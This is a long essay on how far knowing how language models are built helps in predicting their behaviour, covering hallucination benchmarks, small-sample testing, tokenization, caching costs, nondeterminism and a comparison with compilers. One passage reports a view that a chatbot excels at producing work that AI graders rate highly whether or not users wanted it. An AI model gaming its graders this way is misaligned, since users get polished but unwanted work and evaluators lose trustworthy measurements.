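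However, the figures come from short questions that only an expert could answer, asked without web search, so they don't show how often each chatbot is wrong in general. They also apply to particular settings, maximum effort for Astra and high effort for Argon, where effort means how much text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. More effort doesn't always help. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's newer Neon model scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at a higher setting in a test on long professional documents. The weights were the same both times, so even a complete list of them would not be enough to determine the model's behaviour without the settings.

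### How to test a model

Suppose a librarian wants to know how often a chatbot invents references. The librarian should first collect questions from real enquiries, including some on topics with no literature, where the right response is to say so. It helps to write down what counts as a failure before seeing any answers, since a plausible reference with the wrong year is easy to forgive afterwards. Each question should go into a fresh conversation, because earlier messages are part of the model's input. The test should also use the same product and settings as the real work, including web search if readers will have it switched on.

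Since sampling is random, one success proves little, and the librarian should ask each question several times. Artificial Analysis repeats many of its smaller tests three to five times, though it runs the 3,000 questions of the current AA-Omniscience once each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of questions, because asking one question twenty times shows how the model handles that question and gives little evidence of how it will handle the next reader's.

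The librarian should also vary the wording. Readers will ask for "sources on", "three papers about" or "the classic study of" a topic, and the last assumes that such a study exists. If the librarian tests only one phrasing, a model that fails on another will look reliable. The librarian should record the model's version, the date, the settings and the exact wording. *MacBehaviour* reports that researchers often leave out such details, which makes their results impossible to compare.

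Even a careful test gives less assurance than people expect. Say the librarian asks 20 different questions and the chatbot passes on all of them. If its true failure rate on such questions is p, the chance of 20 passes in a row is

(1 − p)²⁰

To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A chatbot that fails on 14% of questions, or one in seven, would still get through the whole test one time in twenty. Statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound. A single failure among the 20 would raise it to about 22%. The bound falls slowly as the test gets longer:

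| Questions asked, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and resemble the ones readers will ask. Asking four questions in five wordings each also gives 20 trials, but the librarian may learn little more from them than from asking each question once.

Small tests are much better at finding large differences between models than small ones. If three models are given 20 questions that none of them can answer, and they behave as they did on AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra will give a wrong answer to about 12 and Argon to about one. That difference is obvious without statistics. Carbon, at 11%, would give about two wrong answers, which is too close to Argon's one for 20 questions to separate them. A user can therefore find out in an afternoon that a chatbot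 habitually guesses, but needs hundreds of questions to show that it almost never does.

For rates that low, users have to rely on published evaluations. A model may have seen published questions in training, but this is probably not a serious problem for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which compares scores on public and private questions for 86 models and finds an average difference of 0.2 points. The company also runs AA-PersonalityBench, which covers 30 traits in how models communicate and might have picked up some of what annoyed Astra's users. Tests in which one AI grades another's free-form work call for more caution, because Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. A published average also may not hold in a reader's own field. In the 2025 results, models from three different companies led the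 six subject areas. It seems sensible to use published tests to choose two or three candidates, and then test those on one's own questions.

### What people infer from one answer

The main objection to relying on behaviour is that few people do any of this. They try a chatbot a few times, form an opinion and apply it to everything else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such opinions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant, recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

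For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model succeed with a question about a television sitcom, for example, didn't change their view of its arithmetic. When people did change their estimate, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds in 46% of cases and right answers in 32%.

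Inferring from one correct answer that someone can also answer a related question works better for people than for language models. Someone who can work out an economic quantity can normally do simple arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B answered the economics question correctly and still got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of three players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, participants who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

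Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their performance. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. For each new question the score is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right has an α of 1. Someone who insists on 99% has an α of 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569. With α at 99 it came last, with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first, with 0.392.

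Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models and so use them where they fail. A better model can therefore do more harm, because people rely on it for more things. But the evidence that GPT-4 was worse than the others is thin, since the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The scores are more worrying than the ranking. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and 0.38 means that people would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, which was true of all eight models.

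The study has other limits. Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, and nobody told them which model had produced it. The final scores depend on BERT's imitation of people's beliefs, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people with years of experience may judge better. But experience can also mislead them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people give too much weight to striking episodes when they update their beliefs. For example, people may overrate a chatbot long after it solved one problem that nobody in their office could.

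Defenders of behavioural knowledge reply that these are mistakes about behaviour, and that systematic testing corrects them. Someone who tests arithmetic directly doesn't need to infer it from economics. This answers much of the objection, because the participants' errors came from guessing across tasks, which a test set drawn from the user's own work largely avoids. But every test set leaves out something that users will later ask. The two football problems were nearly identical, yet a test that included only the one Llama-2 got right would have missed the failure. Testing also helps only if people act on the results, a question for the trials described later. Building a model would not have helped here, though, because nothing in Llama-2's training code shows which of the two football problems it will fail.

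### Behaviour changes with each release

A test result describes one version of a model, and developers soon replace it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. By November, the new GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%. Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in between, but that doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-6 Astra's rate on the revised test was 50%. Users who learned in September that OpenAI's models were guessing less would have been wrong to expect the trend to continue. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

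Sometimes the model changes without the user doing anything. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, and Constantin (2026), in *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'*, reports that the fourth, Neon, replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Anyone who had chosen the app for Argon's 4% rate could no longer assume that the figure applied. Google's previous step, from Argon to Carbon, had nearly tripled that rate while raising the share of correct answers by ten points.

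Knowledge of how models behave goes out of date faster than knowledge of how they are made. The loop that draws one token at a time is the same in GPT-2 and in microgpt, which came out seven years later. A test set stays useful much longer than its results, though. A librarian who has written 59 good questions can put them to each new model and have an answer the same day, as long as somebody notices that the model has changed.

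## The case for knowing how models are made without making one

A test shows how a model handles the questions in it. People who hold the third view also want to predict how the model will handle questions nobody has tried, and they think a good explanation of how models are made can help. People don't need to program anything to learn, for example, that a model receives tokens instead of letters.

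Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, advises users and developers to keep reminding themselves what these systems do. In Shanahan's description, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text. Asking where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed is the same kind of request, although one answer is about the real world and the other about a novel. Shanahan also distinguishes the model from the product around it. For example, a simple chatbot of 2022 put hidden text before the user's question to introduce a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, and the model continued the script.

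Some readers took this to mean that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and explains that the earlier paper was about when words like "belief" are appropriate. Knowing only that a model predicts the next token rules out very little, because models produce both correct proofs and invented references one token at a time. To predict a model's behavior, it is more useful to know what text reaches it, what its training data contained and which answers its developers rewarded.

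Even Karpathy, who called building the code "the only way to go", has recorded long lectures for a general audience that explain each stage of training and require no programming. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) does something similar for researchers without technical training. Barolo argues that some researchers trust chatbots too readily because they seem human, that others dismiss them as black boxes, and that both groups could make better decisions if they knew roughly how chatbots work.

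### Predicting failures from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict where models would fail from the task their developers trained them on, which is mostly predicting the next word of internet text (autoregression). They compared their method to one from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and return for them months later, so a biologist would expect them to remember places better than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food, and they do. McCoy and colleagues expected language models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task is purely mechanical.

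One test used shift ciphers, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, because people use it to hide spoilers, though neither is harder for someone who knows the alphabet. GPT-4 was much better at decoding the shift of 13. Even with that shift, it got 51% of messages right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Given a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

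McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second is how common that answer is as text. For a perfect decoder only one answer would fit at all, so the second factor would make no difference. But suppose a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so that the letters favour the right answer over a more ordinary sentence by only 10 to 1, while the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common. The model will then prefer the wrong answer by 10 to 1. (These numbers are made up, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally do this calculation.)

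In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Decoding letter by letter should make the estimate of fit much more precise. If that estimate rises to 10,000 to 1 in the made-up example, the right answer is favored by 100 to 1 overall. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, which decoded one message correctly after writing out every letter mapping but encoded another incorrectly when it skipped that step.

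McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 often did much better than earlier models but, like them, was less accurate when the correct answer was unlikely text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap returned on harder versions, such as putting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. It was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words as from the first (99.9% against 100%), but it generated far more text when using second letters.

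These scores are now out of date. Today a chatbot that can write and run code can decode any shift cipher exactly with a few lines, although *CipherBank* (2025) still found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 failed on several harder ciphers, often on names. The direction of the prediction held for longer than the scores. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that it couldn't do them.

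Their first paper left out post-training because pretraining took much longer. After testing o1, they concluded that a full analysis must cover every kind of training a system has had. That makes the method harder for outsiders to use, because companies seldom publish exactly what they rewarded. Barolo adds that companies also usually keep the detailed make-up of their training text private, and that fully open models such as OLMo 2, whose developers release the data and code, are rare.

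### Letters and tokens

Because a model receives tokens, one would expect it to have trouble with letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, it got 99.9% right. Models evidently learn how most tokens are spelled but have difficulty using that information.

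A prediction that accounts for how a tokenizer splits text does better than the guess most people would probably make, that familiar words are easier for a model than random strings. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open models tasks with English words and with random strings of the same length. A token holds about 3.2 letters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string, so the model receives the random string in smaller pieces. In 172 of 197 comparisons there was no clear difference, and in 23 of the other 25 the random strings were easier.

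Larni and colleagues also found that accuracy at counting the letters of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. When the models worked through the problem first, it fell only from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to have more letters to count, so tokenization can't explain the whole drop. It also doesn't predict every failure. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several small open models counted letters about as well as random guessing, and that the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. Working through the problem first can also lower accuracy, as it did from 95% to 89% for one Qwen model looking for palindromes.

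The best-known example is that chatbots used to miscount the Rs in "strawberry". Leading models now get it right, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but in November 2025 small changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra R, could still make them answer incorrectly. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question. Passing a famous test is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer has the underlying problem.

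A simple rule, to have the chatbot run code when letters matter, would serve most people as well as knowing the reason for it. Knowing the reason helps more with tasks the rule doesn't mention. Someone who has only heard that chatbots miscount letters may not expect trouble with anagrams, or with extracting characters 40 to 60 from a record. When Larni and colleagues asked models for the text between two character positions in documents of 200 to 500 words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time.

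Tokens also affect cost, because companies charge developers by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Barolo notes that other languages need more tokens to express the same meaning, so the same document costs more in those languages. A change of tokenizer can also raise a developer's bill even if the price per token stays the same. A developer can measure both effects by counting the tokens in a sample of real text, but has to know about tokens to think of doing this.

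### A conversation of forty turns

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. As Shanahan explains, the chatbot's software creates the conversation by giving the model the whole transcript at every turn. A correction made in one chat therefore doesn't affect the next unless the software saves it and adds it to the new transcript, as products with a "memory" feature do.

This has a surprising effect on cost. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation. The first turn sends 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the fortieth 40,000. The total is

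1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,000 × (40 × 41 ÷ 2) = 820,000

although the conversation itself is only 40,000 tokens long. Attaching a long document makes this much worse. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form comes to about 125,000 tokens, so a paper attached at the start would add 5 million tokens over 40 turns.

Companies reduce the cost with caching, which means storing the intermediate results for text they have already processed. They can do this because attention only reaches backwards, so new text at the end doesn't change the calculations for earlier tokens. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill for the 40 turns equals

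40,000 + 0.1 × 780,000 = 118,000

full-price tokens. A tenth was the usual rate until recently, and some new models charge less. The rates below come from OpenAI's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Price of a reused token | Models | Cost of the 40 turns, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | Any model without caching | 820,000 |
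| One half | GPT-4o | 430,000 |
| One quarter | GPT-4.1 | 235,000 |
| One tenth | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 118,000 |
| One twentieth | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 79,000 |
| One fortieth | Claude Fable 5.2 | 59,500 |

The table leaves out the charge for storing new text, which on most recent models raises the price of those tokens to at least 1.25 times the normal rate. With that charge included, the input for 40 turns would cost $0.71 on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $6.56 without caching. If 600 of the tokens in each turn are the model's reply, the output costs another $0.96, which is more than all the input. Oz warns in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of the session's length. The cost of reused text still grows that way, but because that text is charged at a twentieth of the normal rate, it takes about 40 turns to cost as much as the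 new text does at the normal rate.

The rule that long chats are expensive is therefore much less true than it was, but the explanation behind it hasn't changed, and it shows when the rule still applies. Stored results expire (after 30 minutes on OpenAI's cheaper setting), so if someone goes to lunch after turn 40, the next turn could cost about 16 times as much as it would have before lunch. A developer who puts the current time at the top of every prompt changes the first tokens, so the software can't reuse stored results for anything after them.

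Developers could prevent most of this with a rule to put fixed text first and changing text last. They also need to check that their tools have current prices. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models, notes that without Fable 5.1's rate for reused tokens it would count them at full price, overstating their cost 40-fold. Casual users on a flat subscription can start a new chat for each subject. But some businesses pay by the token even for chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card* lists separate prices for input, cached input and output.

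### What the model hasn't read

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. If a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise part of it, often the earliest messages. The model may then break an instruction from the start of the chat because nothing in the remaining text shows that the instruction was given. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The example conversation would need 1,000 turns to fill it, and eight research papers of 125,000 tokens each would also fill it.

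A model can also overlook text inside its context window. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far, which is some reason to expect details to be easier to miss in a longer text. But a trained model can also put nearly all of that weight on one token, so users can't tell from the mechanism how often details go missing. They have to test for that, and can meanwhile follow the simple advice to attach only the pages they need and repeat important instructions.

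A model's pretraining text also stops at a certain date. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025 with a cut-off of September 30, 2024, as Barolo notes, so its pretraining text could not have contained any reviews of GPT-5. Searching the web largely solves this problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell web search to developers at $10 per 1,000 searches. Switching on search for anything recent works well, as long as users can tell which questions depend on recent information. The answer to a question about the tax on an inheritance may have changed last month, even though the question doesn't sound like news. Someone who knows about cut-offs is more likely to ask whether the answer could have changed since the model was trained than whether the topic is new.

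### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Microgpt run this way on a laptop would do so. But *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports that when the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different outputs, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

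Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's work, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab blame the changing load on the server for variation in the order of a chip's sums. Many engineers had thought the order varied because parallel parts of the chip finish at unpredictable times, but He and colleagues showed that this usually isn't the cause. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. This can slightly change the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and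 everything after it may then change too, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

For most purposes, it is enough to know that answers vary and to run every test several times. Knowing why they vary helps people who need identical answers each time, such as an evaluator investigating why a score has changed. The evaluator will know that the company hasn't necessarily altered the model and that setting the temperature to zero won't stop the variation. They could instead use software published by Thinking Machines Lab, which does the sums in the same order for every batch size.

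### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess, from the first section, also suggests what to do about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published the argument in *Nature*. They don't think invented facts are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer, so they propose changing how tests are scored. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

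p − k × (1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ k ÷ (k + 1)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before answering. It sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% confident.

A user can't change how a company trained its model, but can describe a similar penalty in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach without changing the models' weights. The approach can work only if something like confidence affects whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports that idea with experiments that include 1,000 multiple-choice questions GPT-4o could decline to answer.

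A plain instruction may do as well. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling two GPT-4o models to abstain when they lacked evidence stopped them from inventing any answers, though they also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. But such instructions don't always work. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Users of any model still need to check important answers, and those who want to know how often it guesses need test results.

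### Who needs which facts

Some of these failures have largely disappeared from current models. The leading ones can count the Rs in "strawberry", take in several books at once and look up recent events. Developers could fix these failures by training on the problem, enlarging the context window or adding a tool. Guessing is still common in some models, and software still resends the whole conversation at every turn. Someone who learned a list of failures in 2023 and never updated it would now avoid chatbots for tasks they do well.

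| Role | Facts the person uses | What they do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Guessing, cut-off dates, separate chats | Check references, switch on search, start a new chat for a new subject |
| Professional user | The same, plus context windows and tokens | Attach only the pages they need, use code for counting, watch the bill if it is by the token |
| Application developer | Resending, caching, token counts by language | Put fixed text first, estimate costs from real samples |
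| Evaluator | Variation at temperature zero, rewards for guessing, training on famous questions | Repeat runs, penalise wrong answers, write new questions |
| Person who fine-tunes models | How further training changes the weights | Measure hallucination before, during and after training |
| Researcher | All of these, plus the training data and stages | Predict failures before testing, choose models with published data |

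Knowing how models are trained can prevent an expensive mistake in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Teaching a model an organisation's facts could therefore eventually make it less reliable, contrary to what many people would expect. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so newcomers will have to do more of this work themselves with open models or go to other companies.

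One page of rules would give casual users most of what they need, and developers could manage with a longer list. Rules are less useful to evaluators and researchers, because their work includes finding failures that no rule covers yet.

### Where the three views disagree

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Those who favour building expect people who have coded a small model to understand large ones better than people who spent the same hours on good explanations. Those who think it is enough to know how models are made expect little difference between these groups, but they expect people who know the reasons behind the rules to do better than people who know only the rules, especially on tasks the rules don't cover. Those who favour studying behaviour alone doubt that either kind of knowledge will be more useful than testing the model, or that users who learn how it works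 will check its answers more carefully.

The views also differ over how much of a model's behavior people can predict from its recipe. The engineers who make a model know far more about its recipe than any lecture could teach. If they can't predict how it will behave, their customers have little reason to expect that a summary of the recipe will let them do it.

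## How far the comparison with writing a compiler holds

Programmers have long learned how compilers work by writing small ones, and the builders recommend the same for language models. CS336 takes its method from courses in which students write a whole operating system. But the comparison may be limited, because nobody writes a language model's weights the way people write the rules that compilers and operating systems follow.

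### One line through a compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into instructions that a processor can carry out. Suppose the source code contains the line

y = x * 8

The compiler first groups the characters into tokens, which here are y, =, x, * and 8. It then parses them, using the grammar of the programming language to work out how they fit together. The result is a tree with the assignment at the top and two branches, one for y and one for the multiplication, which has x and 8 below it. After checking matters that the grammar doesn't cover, such as whether x is a number, the compiler rewrites the tree as a list of simple steps, called an intermediate form:

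t = x * 8
y = t

Next it looks for ways to make the program faster without changing the result. Multiplication is slower than some other operations on most processors, and this one has a cheap substitute:

t = x << 3

The symbol << shifts a binary number to the left and fills the gap with zeros. Each shift of one place doubles the number, just as writing a zero after a decimal number multiplies it by ten. If x is 5, or 101 in binary, shifting it three places gives 101000, which is 40. Finally, the compiler turns the steps into instructions for a particular processor.

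Anyone who wonders why the multiplication disappeared can find the answer in the compiler's source code. The rule will look something like this:

if the step is a * c, and c = 2ᵏ for some whole number k, replace it with a << k

A reader can see that the rule applies to x * 8, with k = 3, but not to x * 7. They can also easily check that it works for every x, since k doublings multiply a number by 2ᵏ. Deleting the rule would make the compiler output the multiplication again.

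Writing such rules can teach more than reading them, because the obvious version is often wrong. A student might replace x / 8 with a shift of three places to the right, which works for positive numbers. But in C, −1 / 8 is 0, because C drops the fraction, while shifting −1 to the right gives −1 on most machines. A student who tests the rule on a negative number will learn that C's division and the processor's shift round differently.

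*An Incremental Approach to Compiler Construction* (Ghuloum, 2006) describes a compiler with a similar trap. The compiled programs store every whole number n as 4n, so the last two binary digits are always 0, which distinguishes numbers from other kinds of data. To add one to a number, a program therefore adds 4. But if it multiplies 5 by 8 using their stored values, 20 and 32, it gets 640, which it divides by 4 and prints as 160. The student has to divide one of the stored values by 4 before multiplying, and may well discover this by seeing 160 where the test expects 40.

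### What teachers claim for the exercise

Ghuloum wanted to show students that compilers are not "magical artifacts". His tutorial has 24 steps, each short enough for one sitting, and every step ends with a working compiler. In the first step, the language consists only of single integers. Students don't yet know which instructions return a number, so they write a C function that returns 42, run an existing compiler on it and copy the resulting instructions, replacing 42 with their own number. By the end, their compiler handles a large part of a real language, Scheme. *My first fifteen compilers* (2017) is a former student's account of a course with a similar plan. The student had a working compiler at the end of every week, found it "really exciting", and stopped assuming that a compiler's input must be a high-level language.

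In *Making Compiler Design Relevant for Students who will (Most Likely) Never Design a Compiler*, Debray accepts that the vast majority of students will never write a compiler at work, but argues that they will need compiler techniques for other things. For example, a program that turns a written description of a graph into a drawing also has to split text into tokens, parse it, check it and produce output. Students in Debray's course at the University of Arizona begin by writing a translator from the typesetting language LaTeX to HTML. They have about a week and a half, and most of them know very little about LaTeX.

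One of Debray's examples is a teaching assistant who had to write a program that read descriptions of simple abstract machines from a file. He struggled for over a week with the part that read the file, then finished it in under a day after Debray suggested lex and yacc, standard tools for building the front end of a compiler. Nigam (2022) describes the same kind of mistake in a mock letter telling a programmer, "I am afraid to inform you that you have built a compiler." The programmer wanted to add a single feature and, six months later, has a pile of scripts that keep breaking.

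Western University gives its students much the same reason for studying compilers. Text editors use the same string matching that compilers use to find tokens, and a compiler's optimisation methods can help to organise schedules. At EPITA, a French engineering school, 300 students a year write a compiler. *Making compiler construction projects relevant to core curriculums* explains that the school chose the project for reasons unrelated to compilers, since industry won't hire the students for that skill. Most former students say they learned more from it than from any other project.

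This argument only partly carries over to language models. Few programmers build a language model without intending to. But the optimizer and the training loop work in much the same way for networks that process images or proteins, so someone who has written them once can use them elsewhere. Debray also warns that students "compartmentalize their knowledge" and seldom apply a compiler technique to another problem unless a teacher points out the similarity explicitly and repeatedly. If so, students who build a small language model can't be expected to apply what they learned to ChatGPT without help.

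The programmer Steve Yegge made a stronger claim in his 2007 essay "Rich Programmer Food", whose summary says that people who don't know how compilers work "don't know how computers work." *dragon book* (2007), a blog post named after a well-known compiler textbook, quotes this line. The blogger, who had never taken a compiler class, read the textbook one summer and wrote a small compiler, and calls the experience formative. *when should i learn compilers* quotes the same line, but its writer has also seen successful senior engineers who didn't know compilers very well. Increment's *A crash course in compilers* recommends the subject to developers who want to grow, but concedes that most professionals do fine just by learning to use popular languages well.

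The evidence is thin. It consists of classroom stories and the opinions of people who finished the course. None of these teachers compared students who wrote a compiler with similar students who spent the time on something else. Former students may also remember a project as the most instructive because it was the most work. The lessons EPITA's students report may be mostly about how to write a large program, which would be a good reason to assign the project but wouldn't show that people must write a compiler to understand one.

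### Correct output

A compiler has a specification. The C standard defines what each valid program should do, so a compiler that makes the program do something else is wrong, even if the result looks sensible. The standard also requires some results that look like mistakes. In C, −1 counts as greater than 1 if the 1 is an unsigned integer, a type that can't hold negative numbers, because C first converts the −1 to that type and gets a very large number.

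Yang, Chen and colleagues used this in Csmith, a program that writes random C programs to test compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, so they didn't have to work out the correct output beforehand. Since each program had only one correct output, any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually showed which. The hard part was writing programs with only one meaning, because the 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers choose among several options in another 52. Csmith is 40,000 lines long, 200 times the length of microgpt, mostly because it has to avoid these cases.

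The same method doesn't work for chatbots. If three of them write a letter of condolence, the letters will differ and all three may be good. Voting can also fail when a question has one right answer. Chatbots gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, all of them wrong, so a vote among those titles could not have produced the right one. Some companies publish documents about how their models should behave, but these describe aims in ordinary prose, and careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer meets them.

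A student who writes a compiler can learn whether each piece is right by checking it against the language standard. Someone who writes a training program can check the code in a similar way, for instance by comparing the gradients it computes with how the loss changes when the weights are changed slightly. But no test of the code shows whether the model it produces will answer questions well.

### Rules that people wrote

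Made of Bugs' *Computers can be understood*, an essay by a systems engineer, describes the attitude that good programmers bring to compilers. The engineer writes that "there is no magic", because every layer of software follows rules. Most behaviour in one layer can be explained by the layer below, whose source code is often public, so programmers can reason backwards from a fault. If a field in memory is empty when it shouldn't be, something must have emptied it, and perhaps only three lines of code can do that. The engineer has seen experts on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, find the cause of a bug from a single crash report. Engineers on Solaris, another operating system, reportedly aimed to explain every crash that way.

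Nobody can trace an invented dissertation title back to a line of the training program in this way. The lines that adjust the weights are the same whether the model later gives the right title, the wrong one or none. Notes on the CS336 lecture, in *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization*, give the principle behind the course's unit on data as "The model does what the data tells it to." A compiler engineer who finds a wrong rule can correct it. To fix a wrong title, an engineer can change the data or the rewards and train the model further, but must then test whether the change worked and whether it made other answers worse.

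A different comparison, from a 2017 essay by Karpathy, seems fairer to the builders. It treats the training data as source code, training as compiling, and the finished network as the compiled program. On this view, people who write a training program have written the compiler, and it would be odd to complain that they haven't read every program it compiles. But while someone who knows a compiler well can look at y = x * 8 and predict that the compiler will use a bit shift, no one can predict in the same way how training on a page of text will change what a model does. The training program calculates exactly how much to change each weight, but the programmer still can't tell from those numbers how the model's answers will change.

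Small compilers also have more in common with large ones than this comparison suggests for language models. Ghuloum complains that textbook compilers are too simple and often produce code for imaginary machines, so his produces code for real Intel processors. To translate "if A then B, else C", it writes instructions that evaluate A and jump to C when A is false. A commercial compiler may rearrange those instructions to save time, but the compiled program must still do B or C in the same circumstances. A student who has written the simple version therefore knows what the commercial compiler's output will do, though not how fast it will run. (What carries over from small language models to large ones is a question for later.)

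### Leaks from the layer below

Builders also argue that people need to know the layer beneath the one they work with because abstractions leak. The phrase comes from Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek. His essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, published on Joel on Software, states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His first example is TCP, the protocol that delivers data over the internet complete and in order. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose or reorder data, and it hides these failures by sending the missing pieces again. But if the network cable is cut, TCP can't hide that.

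Many of the leaks Spolsky describes affect speed. SQL, a language for querying databases, lets people describe the data they want and leaves the method to the software. Yet on some servers the query "a=b and b=c and a=c" runs much faster than "a=b and b=c", although the extra condition follows from the other two. Knowing SQL isn't enough to explain the difference, so a programmer has to study the steps the server chose. Spolsky concludes that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning."

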